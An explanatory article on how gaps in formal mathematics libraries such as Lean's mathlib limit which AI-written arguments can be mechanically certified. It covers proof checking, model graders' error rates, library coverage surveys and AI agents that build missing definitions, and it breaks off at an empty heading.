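# How gaps in formal libraries limit which AI outputs can be checked rigorously

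## Two ways to check an AI's argument

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that mechanically checks every logical step of a proof that a person or AI system has written as code. Mathematicians have used these programs to confirm famous results like the four-colour theorem. Proof assistants matter for AI because language models now write long mathematical and scientific arguments faster than people can read them. A proof assistant can determine whether an argument is correct if every object in it has a formal definition. Where definitions are missing, the usual substitute is a model grader, a language model that reads the argument in ordinary language and judges whether it is correct.

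### One claim, checked twice

*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, uses the example that the square of an odd number is odd. An AI might argue for this as follows. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is twice a whole number plus one, so n² is odd.

Lean cannot check that paragraph as it stands. Someone, or some program, first has to write in code what "odd" means and what the claim is:

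```lean
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. The line starting with `def` defines `IsOdd`. A natural number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. (`Prop` marks this as something true or false, rather than, for example, a number.) The line starting with `theorem` is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in code: given a natural number n and a hypothesis `h` that n is odd, n times n is odd. The proof belongs after `by`, but there isn't one yet, so `sorry` is there as a placeholder.

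Lean accepts `sorry` so that people can write a statement before they have a proof, or finish a long proof piece by piece. According to Lean's reference manual, every `sorry` becomes an axiom called `sorryAx`, which the command `#print axioms` lists for any theorem that depends on it. The command is worth running because the tick marks in Lean's editor appear even when a theorem depends on an earlier lemma whose proof contains `sorry`. AXLE's *verify proof*, an online checking tool, can also use files like the one above. It takes a statement ending in `sorry` and a candidate proof, and checks whether the proof establishes that same statement.

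Here is a proof that would pass:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by subst hk; ring⟩
```

The `obtain` line unpacks the hypothesis into a number k and the equation n = 2k + 1, named `hk`. The `exact` line supplies the number that the definition of `IsOdd` requires and a proof that it works. The number is 2k² + 2k, as in the ordinary version. For the proof, `subst` replaces n with 2k + 1 and `ring` does the algebra.

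Commands such as `obtain` and `ring` are tactics, small programs that assemble a proof. Nobody has to trust them, because every tactic must produce a proof in Lean's core language. The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects that proof. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, explains that keeping the kernel small lets users ignore any bug in the search for a proof and rely only on the final check. Several independent kernels exist to guard against bugs in any one of them. On the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page, the fastest rechecks all of mathlib in 63 seconds.

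If the kernel accepts a formal proof, that proof is a certificate for one particular formal statement. It doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

A model grader can read an argument in ordinary prose, without translation into a formal language. It returns an opinion in the format its operators request, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a mark out of ten. The verifier in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) lists where it finds errors in a paper, and another language model decides whether those places match the errors that the paper's author later corrected. *Turing Agent* (2026) surveys other graders, some of which compare the argument with a reference proof, while others check the deductions one at a time and separate unresolved steps from demonstrated errors.

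Suppose the AI leaves out the 4k and writes (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 1. It then concludes that n² = 2(2k²) + 1, so n² is odd, which is true even though the argument is wrong. In Lean, the `exact` line would now give 2k² as the number, `ring` would fail to prove the equation, and there would be no certificate. A good grader would very likely catch the slip too, in school algebra this short. In a long research argument it might miss a similar slip, and its comments would read just as smoothly. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fluent explanations made wrong conclusions harder for people to reject.

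### Certificates and verdicts

A certificate is about a formal statement, and a verdict is about a text. Each leaves a different hole.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what people mean by "odd". If the `+ 1` were deleted from the definition of `IsOdd`, the theorem named `odd_square` would be about even numbers. It would still be true, and Lean would certify it after a small change to the proof. A person who wants to use the certificate therefore has to read the definition. They also have to check the premises. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for economics, says that a compiled statement is correct up to its assumed premises. But the reader has to examine only the statement and the definitions it depends on, even if the proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines.

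A model's verdict covers the whole argument as written, including the parts that no one has formalized, but no one is obliged to accept it. The verdict may change if another model judges the argument or if the same content is phrased differently. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language models grade Lean translations of textbook statements from 0 to 10, and found nine pairs that received different grades even though Lean could prove the two translations in each pair equivalent.

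Running both checks on the same material shows the trade-off between certainty and reach. *ProofPatch* (2026) used both to test whether formal statements faithfully translated their informal originals. The kernel provided evidence against a translation only when Lean could prove, for example, that the formal statement was false or its hypotheses contradictory, which happened for 47 statements. A language-model judge assessed 1,487 statements and flagged 906. The judge agreed with the kernel evidence on 40 of the 47, and the reference label matched the kernel evidence in five of the other seven cases. The formal evidence was therefore usually right, but it was available for only a small fraction of the statements that needed checking.

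Two rates describe a checker's mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid arguments that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid arguments that it fails. Accuracy alone can hide either rate. Suppose a grader passes 88 of 90 valid arguments and 4 of 10 invalid ones. It is right 94 times out of 100, but its false acceptance rate is 40 per cent. The false acceptance rate matters more than accuracy to someone who is about to build on an argument because the grader passed it.

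Apart from kernel bugs, a proof assistant never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement it is given. But a sound argument can fail to get a certificate because the AI could not fill in some step in Lean, or because nobody could formalize the statement. A missing certificate is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

### What a formal library supplies

The definition of `IsOdd` above was only an illustration. Mathlib already defines this notion as `Odd` and contains a theorem that the product of two odd numbers is odd, so a user could replace the whole proof with one citation of that theorem. A formal library is a shared body of definitions and proved theorems that new formal work can build on. Without one, almost nothing of interest would be practical to prove.

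Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, illustrates this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors: (v·w)² ≤ (v·v)(w·w). A proof that needs the inequality can cite it from the library and move on. The Zulip Chat Archive (2021), a record of the Lean community's discussions, preserves a small case. Kunhao Zheng wanted to show that (2x + 3y)² ≤ 13(x² + y²) for all real x and y. The proof sets v = (2, 3) and w = (x, y) and then has this line:

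```lean
have h₀ := real_inner_mul_inner_self_le v w
```

Here `h₀` is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to v and w. Since v·w is 2x + 3y and v·v is 4 + 9 = 13, only arithmetic remains. Isabelle's libraries also contain the inequality. *An Experiment* (2021), a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog, describes how a single search engine query answered a colleague's question about the inequality.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) maps the library as 308,129 declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) with 8.4 million links between them, or about 27 per declaration. A theorem near the research frontier depends on many layers of earlier work, and every layer has to be in the library.

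Mathlib dates from 2017, when Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split it off from Lean's core library. Hales puts its present size at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Many of them are volunteers, and every contribution undergoes human review. According to *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), anyone may propose or comment on a change, but one of about 30 maintainers has to approve it. Automatic checks confirm that the whole library still compiles and that nobody has added a `sorry` or an extra axiom. Programs called linters look for bad style and common traps. One prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers.

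Although a kernel checks every proof, Baanen and colleagues justify human review mainly on grounds of design. There are usually several ways to set up a definition, and a poor choice makes everything later harder to state and prove. Review also helps people who want to rely on a certificate, because a definition that experts have read and thousands of later theorems use is much less likely to be wrong than one an AI has just written for a single proof.

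### Size and coverage

None of these totals measures coverage, the share of a field's definitions and basic theorems that a formal library holds. Line counts are an especially bad guide to it. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, five times the length of mathlib, to prove one theorem. People cut another AI-written proof, on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 without changing what it proved. Line counts can also mislead when comparing proof assistants. Baanen and colleagues report 4.8 million lines for Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 3.7 million for the library of Mizar, an older system, but about half of the Isabelle archive's articles concern particular algorithms, so Mizar's library may well hold more mathematics.

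Counting definitions is better, though still misleading. In May 2026 de Moura estimated that mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research mathematics. That is under one per cent of the 133,810 definitions that *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (Yuan, 2026) reports were already in the library by July. But for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 recent papers from that journal and judged that mathlib had every definition needed to state the main result of only 40.

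Both estimates could be right. Definitions depend on one another, and if a field's central notion is missing, none of that field's theorems can be stated, even if the library has thousands of other definitions. Definitions also differ in how much work they take. `IsOdd` took one line, but for 30 of the 207 papers, Browning and colleagues thought that formalizing the missing definitions would be a major research project.

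### Where the words run out

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years, by Hales's account. Autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, has made this work much faster. The Fermat project took 11 days. The kernel checks the proof that the AI produces, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original text. Still, it is now realistic to ask for a certificate for arguments in well-covered fields.

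Suppose an AI produces an argument outside those fields, for example in Kähler geometry, one of several areas whose theorems Browning and colleagues describe as "often essentially impossible to even state right now". Someone who tries to write the formal statement in Lean will get an error at the first undefined term, before they can attempt a proof. Building the missing theory may take a long time, so most people with a deadline will instead give the text to a model grader and accept its error rates.

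Library coverage therefore matters for scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Certificates are about the best of these methods, because a person who has inspected a short statement and its definitions can rely on a proof far too long to read. But they are available only where contributors have built the library, which is mostly in pure mathematics. *TheoremGraph* (2026), which covers 25 Lean libraries, counts 351,397 declarations in mathlib and 8,205 in the physics library. When an AI does physics, much of its reasoning uses terms that Lean has no definition for, and a grader's verdict is often the only automatic check on those parts.

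## Find out whether the claim can be stated in an existing library

Anyone who wants a certificate for an AI's argument should check early whether Lean has definitions for everything the claim mentions. For current research in pure mathematics, the survey by Browning and colleagues of 207 *Annals of Mathematics* papers from 2020 to mid-2026 gives a decent estimate of how often Lean has them.

### The Annals survey

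The team rated each paper from 1 to 5 for how hard its main theorem would be to state in Lean. A 1 means that mathlib already has every definition needed. A 5 means that adding the missing definitions would take a major research project. The ratings are estimates and cover only the statement, so a theorem rated 1 can still have a very hard proof.

Over ten months, the team wrote 50 of the statements in Lean by hand and then published them without proofs, as a challenge for AI systems.

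| Rating | Papers | Statements written | Proved by 2 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

Seventy-seven papers (37 per cent) got a 1 or a 2, and 74 got a 4 or a 5. The 50 statements divide by subject as follows. A paper can count towards more than one subject.

| Subject | Papers | Statements written | Share |
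| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 | 61.5% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| Probability | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Manifolds and cell complexes | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Dynamical systems | 21 | 4 | 19.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 | 14.8% |
| Several complex variables | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 | 11.1% |
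| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Lie groups | 16 | 0 | 0.0% |

The percentages in the last column reflect both mathlib's coverage of each field and what the team chose to work on. The team started with the easiest statements, which raises the share for fields that mathlib covers well, but they also tried to include a wide range of subjects, which raises it for fields that mathlib covers badly. The total of 50 also depends on how much work the team could do in ten months. They wrote nearly all the statements rated 1 but fewer than a third of those rated 2, so a field whose papers mostly got a 2 will look less well covered than it is. The counts are also so small that one more combinatorics paper would move that field's share by almost eight points.

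Still, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 8 of 13 and 0 of 16, and the team names Lie theory among the areas whose theorems mostly cannot be stated in Lean. The share of each field's papers rated 1 or 2 would be a better measure, but Browning and colleagues report the ratings only for all fields combined.

The figure for partial differential equations may be low partly because of how people write about them. The team found that authors in some areas rely on conventions that experts know but nobody writes down. For example, a "solution" of an equation may be a function that satisfies it in the ordinary sense or one of several kinds of weak solution, and a "Fourier transform" may be a function or a distribution. The team could not always tell from a paper which was meant. Even a library that contained all these definitions would not resolve the ambiguity, and the same problem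 will arise when an AI writes an argument in prose.

The 50 statements went up on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for formal proofs, on 17 August 2026, and within seven weeks it had accepted proofs of 40. Axiom Prover had proved all 40, and the next best system had proved 34. Anyone could submit, with any amount of computing power, any number of attempts and any amount of human help, so the 80 per cent success rate shows what the best-equipped entrants managed, not how an arbitrary model would do.

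The statements rated 2 did better than those rated 1, so how hard a theorem is to state seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to prove. Several theorems in the set about finite groups are elementary to state, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of that classification is more than ten thousand pages long, and no one has formalized it yet.

For this kind of mathematics, stating a theorem formally is now often harder than getting a certificate for it. Four out of five of the theorems the team managed to state had a certificate within weeks, but those 40 make up only 19 per cent of the papers in the survey.

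### Benchmarks leave out what cannot be stated

Benchmark scores can hide gaps in a formal library if claims that are hard to state are removed before testing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes ArXivLean, a set of 41 results from recent preprints that models must prove in Lean. To build it, the researchers used one model to extract theorem-like claims from abstracts and keep only those that looked expressible with existing mathlib definitions. A second model wrote the Lean statements and was told to drop any claim that would need substantial new definitions. The researchers also discarded every statement that failed to compile. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, proved 17 per cent of the remaining statements.

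Under a similar rule on Lean's leaderboard page, LeanEval problems should be stateable mostly with definitions already in mathlib, plus perhaps a page of extra setup.

This is reasonable, since nobody can score a proof of a theorem that has no formal statement. But the score is then a success rate among claims that Lean can already express, so it overstates how much of mathematics a system can check. Suppose a system proves 80 per cent of the theorems it receives in Lean, and 37 per cent of the papers in some journal are easy enough to state. The system would then certify about 30 per cent of that journal's main results. The missing papers are also spread unevenly across fields, so even a perfect score on ArXivLean would not help someone with an argument in Kähler geometry.

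In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields and wrote Lean statements for 298. They kept the other 23 for tests in ordinary language because mathlib lacked what their Lean statements needed.

One of their examples comes from a textbook on Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces. The Bishop–Gromov inequality implies that if a space is everywhere at least as curved (in the sense of Ricci curvature) as a standard space, such as a sphere, then a ball in that space has no more volume than a ball of the same radius in the standard space. The problem is to show that if the two volumes are equal, the ball has the same constant curvature as the standard space.

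This is an exercise for graduate students, far from the research frontier, but stating it in Lean would require definitions of sectional curvature, Ricci curvature, geodesic balls, Riemannian volume and the standard spaces. Yuan and colleagues found that mathlib had some foundations for Riemannian manifolds but not many of the more specialized parts. It also lacked the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which a standard proof uses, so a proof would still take significant work even if someone wrote all five definitions.

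### How many definitions are missing?

The Annals project also started an argument about how much work remains. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project, had been saying that mathlib was about 1,000 definitions short of what modern research needs, a figure close to the one de Moura gave in May. In a February 2026 thread on the Lean community's chat server, *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, Commelin (2026) asked where the number came from and said he would have guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib had 124,201 definitions at the time, so a shortfall of 1,000 would make it 99 per cent complete, but to Commelin it felt more like 10 per cent or less.

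Buzzard replied that his group had looked at about 250 recent Annals papers and written down what was missing. He had hoped to find a few frequently needed definitions for his postdocs to start with, but nothing came up as often as 20 times. He posted a list of roughly 100 items that he thought would cover most of the decade's Annals papers. He then doubled it to allow for a second journal with different tastes, and added two further definitions for each item, for a total of about 600.

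Most of the replies challenged the "two further definitions". Robin Carlier estimated that one item on the list, K-theory for stable infinity-categories, was at least a hundred intermediate definitions away from mathlib, none of them easy. Michael Rothgang, a symplectic geometer, thought that "symplectic geometry", also one item, could expand into a few dozen definitions or perhaps hundreds. Buzzard then changed his claim to "under 1000 key definitions", where a key definition may require others.

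Joseph Myers thought that if the Annals needed 1,000 definitions, mathematics as a whole probably needed at least 10,000. He later argued that even 10,000 might be far too low, because covering modern mathematics would take well over 100 graduate textbooks, each with well over 100 definitions of its own.

Buzzard gave an example of how one item turns into many. A recent Annals theorem mentions a "cuspidal automorphic representation". Roughly, the chain of definitions behind that phrase goes like this:

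1. An element g of a group of matrices is *unipotent* if some power of g − 1 is zero. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Subtracting the identity leaves a matrix whose square is zero.
2. A *unipotent subgroup* consists of such elements.
3. A *reductive group* is a group given by polynomial equations that has no connected normal unipotent subgroup except the trivial one. The invertible n × n matrices are an example.
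4. An *automorphic form* is a function on a reductive group that is unchanged by a certain large discrete subgroup and satisfies conditions on smoothness and growth.
5. An *automorphic representation* is, loosely, one of the irreducible pieces of a space of automorphic forms under the group's action.
6. It is *cuspidal* if the functions in it average to zero over certain unipotent subgroups.

The first step takes two lines in Lean, since mathlib already has `IsNilpotent` for things with a power equal to zero:

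```lean
def IsUnipotentElement {R : Type*} [Ring R] (g : R) : Prop :=
  IsNilpotent (g - 1)
```

The fourth step is much harder. Stating in Lean that a function on the group is smooth requires a proof that the group's real points form a smooth manifold, so someone must first show how to turn a smooth algebraic variety over the real numbers into a manifold. Buzzard noted that this would probably require results such as the implicit function theorem. So people sometimes have to prove theorems before they can finish a definition.

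Chains like this overlap, which supports the lower estimates. Once someone has defined reductive groups for one paper, every later paper about them can reuse the definition. Multiplying Carlier's hundred by the length of Buzzard's list would therefore give too high a total.

Prerequisites explain only part of the disagreement. Mathematicians often have several equivalent versions of a concept and never say which one is the definition. Myers pointed out that formalizers have to pick one and then prove the others equivalent to it, which can be hard. A definition is also of little use without basic lemmas about it. Bryan Wang gave the example of a group, whose definition would be no good without the surrounding theory. That theory is so large that it has its own top-level folder in mathlib. David Holmes found it very easy to define abelian schemes, a kind of geometric group, but when he tried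 to prove that they are commutative, as every textbook says, he still had several `sorry`s left.

Buzzard and Myers were therefore counting different things, as Buzzard more or less accepted by the end. Buzzard's number covers the headline theorems of a journal, while Myers's covers what people need to work in a field. Someone checking an AI's argument is usually closer to Myers's position, because the argument will have intermediate lemmas with their own terms, which also need to be defined in Lean.

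The total number of definitions on the statistics page doesn't support either side. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that it rose from 124,201 in February to about 135,000 in August, and that software generates many of the entries automatically. At that rate, mathlib would have added Buzzard's 1,000 missing definitions in under three weeks if they were typical of the entries counted.

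### What has arrived since

Lists of missing topics go out of date, though more slowly than that growth suggests. Buzzard (2025), in *What definitions are missing in mathlib?*, asked the community for examples in June 2025, and one item on his own list, group homology, had already been added. Riemannian manifolds were in progress, and mathlib had the foundations by the time of *MathAdv*. But Buzzard listed "Riemannian geometry" again in February 2026, and in October 2026 Browning and colleagues still included it among the areas whose theorems are often impossible to state. Shimura varieties and automorphic representations appeared on all three lists, which span 16 months.

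Some concepts are being formalized but are not yet in the library. By June 2025, Joël Riou had formalized a construction central to K-theory in his own copy of mathlib. In February 2026 he said that he could define the higher K-groups of rings within a few hours, but that getting them into mathlib might take much longer. Work on de Rham cohomology and the profinite completion of a group was also under way that month. Anyone who needs one of these should check the current library and pending contributions before concluding that it is unavailable.

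### Why some fields have so little

Mathlib grows in the subjects people want to work on. Buzzard called his 2025 list "highly skewed", because it held what he needed for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and number theory has benefited from such projects. Even an elementary subject can remain missing from Mathlib if nobody leads a project that needs it.

Knots are the standard example. In the February thread, Kim Morrison called it embarrassing that mathlib had "zero usable material" on them. A knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Knot theorists need more than this definition, because they also work with flat diagrams of knots and rules for changing them, and they constantly switch between the two descriptions. Morrison thought that proving the descriptions equivalent would be a big project, and that without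 such equivalences people would be "barely off the ground". David Ledvinka, one of the Annals team, said the team could probably state their knot theory paper in a silly way without defining a knot, but would then be no closer to a proof.

Coverage of graph theory was better but still thin. Mathlib had graphs, but in February it lacked undergraduate topics such as cuts, flows, edge colourings and dominating sets, according to a list by Snir Broshi. Some of the missing topics had contributions pending. Shreyas Srinivas was surprised that flows were missing, having written a definition twice. Myers said people were only beginning to learn what good graph theory definitions look like in Lean, and had recently been discussing how to express something as basic as contracting an edge.

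Combinatorics, which includes graph theory, still has the highest share in the Annals table, but the table covers only 13 papers, and Myers remarked that combinatorialists publish less in general journals. Combinatorial theorems can also be easy to state from scratch, in terms of finite sets and numbers, but an AI's argument about network flows would not have that advantage.

Some definitions are missing because it is hard to decide what they should be. Buzzard mentioned exchanging around 200 messages about a single master's-level definition, with more still to discuss. Kalle Kytölä explained the difficulty with contour integrals, which are integrals of a function f along a path γ in the complex plane. The usual formula is

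∫ f(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt,

which needs the path to have a derivative. One of the main theorems says that for a well-behaved f the integral stays the same when the path is deformed continuously. A continuous deformation can pass through paths with no derivative, though, and for these the formula makes no sense. There is another definition that works for every continuous path, but only if f is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense). A library therefore needs both, along with a proof that they agree where they overlap. Most textbooks get by without spelling this out.

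Someone then has to review the code. AI has made definitions easier to write, but the number of people who can approve them has hardly changed. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open contributions in August 2025, and their dashboard showed that one reorganization of a topology file had been in review for 75 days. A year later Rothgang counted 28 maintainers, roughly as many as before, and 32 other reviewers. He complained that people were submitting AI-generated contributions they did not understand, which he thought could burn out the reviewers.

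Reviewers also disagree about what belongs in mathlib. Rothgang calls its scope controversial and lists the maintainers' expertise among the practical considerations. The need for that expertise makes it harder for a field with no maintainer to get started.

### Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar

If mathlib lacks a definition, another proof assistant's library may have it. In *Size of lean/mathlib*, Huch (2025) knew of eight systems with libraries of over a million lines.

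Isabelle is the obvious place to look for analysis. Baanen and colleagues, who work on mathlib, say that Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs still has the strongest complex analysis library. When a user asked around 2020 which undergraduate subjects Isabelle covered, Manuel Eberl, now one of the archive's editors, answered that it had a fair amount of logic, real and complex analysis, ordinary differential equations, number theory, measure theory and probability. It was weaker in algebra, with no Galois theory and not much ring theory, and Eberl knew of no algebraic geometry. He also said it had little on partial differential equations, statistics and optimization, though Mohammad Abdulaziz objected that it had several major results in combinatorial optimization. The gaps Eberl listed may have closed in the six years since.

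Rocq's main mathematical library, Mathematical Components, has about 150,000 lines, far fewer than mathlib, but people have used Rocq to formalize the four-colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups of odd order. Rocq's logic, like Lean's, has dependent types, which Baanen and colleagues say make it more natural to express objects such as schemes and vector bundles. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, uses mathlib because many other systems have no comparable foundations for advanced algebra.

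Mizar is harder to place. *AIProver* (2026) drew on both Lean and Mizar for a set of theorems with proofs in three fields:

| Field | Mathlib and CSLib (a Lean library for computer science) | Mizar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 10,200 | 18,300 |
| Logic and foundations | 5,900 | 8,000 |
| Number theory | 2,700 | 13,800 |

These figures give Mizar five times as much number theory as Lean, which is almost certainly wrong. The Lean theorems came from folders on each topic, while the Mizar ones came from any paper that matched a set of keywords. Theorems also differ in size between libraries. In Huch's discussion, people pointed out that mathlib can automatically generate a theorem about addition from one about multiplication. They also noted that it stores something close to the Heine–Borel theorem as `instProperSpaceReal`, where a search for the word "theorem" would miss it.

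Counting well-known theorems gives a better comparison, although it is a poor guide to how well the libraries cover current research. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 famous theorems that people use to compare proof assistants. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) found public proofs of 58 of them in all four of Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light.

Finding a result in another system doesn't help much unless someone can translate it. A Lean user cannot cite an Isabelle theorem, even when both libraries contain the same mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models could translate between the four systems. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced acceptable statements in 29.1 per cent of cases and complete proofs in 10.5 per cent. The models had only one attempt at each translation and couldn't use error messages to correct it, so a current AI agent would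 probably do much better.

Differences between libraries hindered translation far more than differences between logics. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7 per cent of the proofs in files that carried all their own definitions, but only 5.2 per cent in files that used a real library, because it had to find the counterpart of every lemma, under a different name and perhaps in a different form, or do without it. Lean and Rocq share one foundation, and Isabelle and HOL Light share another, but translation within the same foundation was hardly easier than translation between the two.

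A translation that Lean accepts may still differ in meaning from the original. Wu and colleagues tested 322 such statements, and an automatic check confirmed only 54 per cent as equivalent to the reference version. The check misses some true equivalences, so the rest are not all wrong. Even without a faithful translation, a proof in Isabelle is good evidence that a theorem is true, and someone writing the Lean version can use it as a detailed guide.

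### Testing a particular claim

Figures for a whole field give only a rough idea of the odds that a given claim can be stated in an existing library. To check one claim, you can list every technical term in it and look each one up in the library. If you want to certify the whole argument, the list also needs the terms in its lemmas.

The search tool LeanSearch takes ordinary English, so "convex cone" finds the right definition. Loogle is more exact and searches by Lean name or by the types of the objects involved. Rothgang also recommends a mathlib phrasebook and scrolling through the file that contains a related result.

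A failed search does not prove that a concept is missing, because mathlib prefers general notions to familiar ones. It has no separate definition of a vector space, for example, since a vector space is a module (a more general structure) over a field. Here is the statement that every vector space has a basis:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (K V : Type*) [Field K] [AddCommGroup V] [Module K V] :
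    Module.Free K V := by
  sorry
```

The Lean statement contains neither "vector space" nor "basis". The bracketed terms make V a module over the field K, and `Module.Free` means that V has a basis. Someone searching only for the textbook terms might conclude that Lean cannot express one of the first theorems of linear algebra.

The community's lists can save some time. Mathlib's website has an overview of the library's contents, a list of undergraduate topics it covers, a companion list of those still missing, and a "1000+ theorems" page that tracks named theorems. But Wang (2025) started the discussion *What is not yet in mathlib?* because mathematicians found it hard to tell from such pages what mathlib lacked, and no general page listed missing concepts. Rothgang, who helps to maintain the lists, said there that some sections of the overview were probably out of date and that the theorem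 list, which comes from Wikipedia, omitted about 900 named theorems. Recent results often have no name, so a list of named theorems can miss them too. If a topic is marked as done on one of these lists, no further search is needed, but its absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't been formalized.

If mathlib lacks a term, other libraries are worth searching. Reservoir is a registry of Lean packages, and Lean Pool collects significant projects, although two projects in Lean Pool may define the same thing in incompatible ways. AI-built libraries may also have the missing term.

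The last test is to write the claim in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. If Lean accepts it and every term comes from mathlib, the claim can be stated. A language model can write the first draft, but it may fill a gap by inventing a definition, and the file will still compile. Yuan and colleagues told their model to use existing definitions and to write a new one only if mathlib lacked the concept. Anyone reading the draft should check for lines that begin with `def` or `structure`, because each marks either a gap in mathlib or an existing definition that the model failed to find. This test doesn't show whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the original claim.

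Yuan and colleagues still needed experts to decide which gaps were serious. A missing term may need only a two-line definition, as "unipotent element" does, or it may require formalizing a whole theory. You can tell which by looking up the terms its textbook definition depends on, then the terms those depend on, until everything left is in mathlib. For the volume problem in Riemannian geometry, that search starts with five missing definitions and a missing inequality.

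## Build the missing definitions and lemmas

Someone has to write those five definitions and prove the inequality before the volume problem can get a certificate. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it search mathlib, edit files, run Lean and read the error messages.

### Search, write, compile, repeat

Take "unipotent element" again. An agent that has found `IsNilpotent` in mathlib and written the two-line definition of `IsUnipotentElement` still needs a few lemmas about it. An easy one is that 1 is unipotent:

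```lean
theorem isUnipotentElement_one {R : Type*} [Ring R] :
    IsUnipotentElement (1 : R) := by
  exact IsNilpotent.zero
```

`IsNilpotent.zero` is mathlib's lemma that 0 is nilpotent. Lean rejects the proof with a type mismatch, because the goal is about 1 − 1 and the lemma is about 0. The agent reads the error, finds the lemma `sub_self` (a − a = 0) and tries again:

```lean
theorem isUnipotentElement_one {R : Type*} [Ring R] :
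    IsUnipotentElement (1 : R) := by
  unfold IsUnipotentElement
  rw [sub_self]
  exact IsNilpotent.zero
```

This time Lean accepts it. Larger gaps need the same cycle many more times, plus some way to decide what to build first.

### Theo, from a paper to Lean

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes Theo, a system that produces Lean code from a research paper. One model session, the orchestrator, gives each job to a separate agent. The first agent extracts the main theorem with every definition and assumption behind it. Another lists the concepts that mathlib lacks, placing each after the ones it depends on. Several agents then write competing definitions of each concept.

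Theo tests these definitions much as programmers test software. For each concept, an agent chooses well-known facts that any correct definition should satisfy, and other agents try to prove them. If someone had dropped the `+ 1` from `IsOdd`, for example, no agent could prove that 3 is odd. Theo ranks the competing definitions by how many of these lemmas the agents proved, by whether other models rate the Lean code as matching the text, and by length. If the agents can't prove a lemma, the definition may be wrong, or it may be correct but too awkward to work with, and either is a reason to rewrite it.

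To prove the main theorem, Theo first writes an argument in ordinary language, splits it into lemmas and states each one in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then proves the theorem from those lemmas, and only afterwards tries to prove the lemmas themselves. This order avoids wasted work on lemmas that look sensible but may turn out to be too weak for the step that needs them. When a proof fails, the agent reports the reason, and the orchestrator can go back to any earlier stage, including the definitions.

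Theo may also accept as axioms results that the paper cites from earlier work. This saves a lot of work, but anyone who relies on the certificate then has to trust those results and check that the axioms state them correctly.

The team ran Theo on seven papers, mostly in combinatorics and theoretical computer science, and human experts checked the formal statements. Two of the proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's own, and the other five used one to three extra axioms. For a paper by Huy Tuan Pham, the extra axiom was an inequality from the paper itself. Theo had found a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof of that inequality, so it could not complete the proof, although the inequality may still be true.

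At list prices, the tokens for all seven papers would have cost $13,681. The cheapest was a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, at $438, and the most expensive was a paper on mixtures of Gaussians, at $4,527. The team paid about $1,200 because it used flat-rate subscriptions over six months. It formalized only the main theorems and left out the algorithms in several of the papers.

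### AutoformBench

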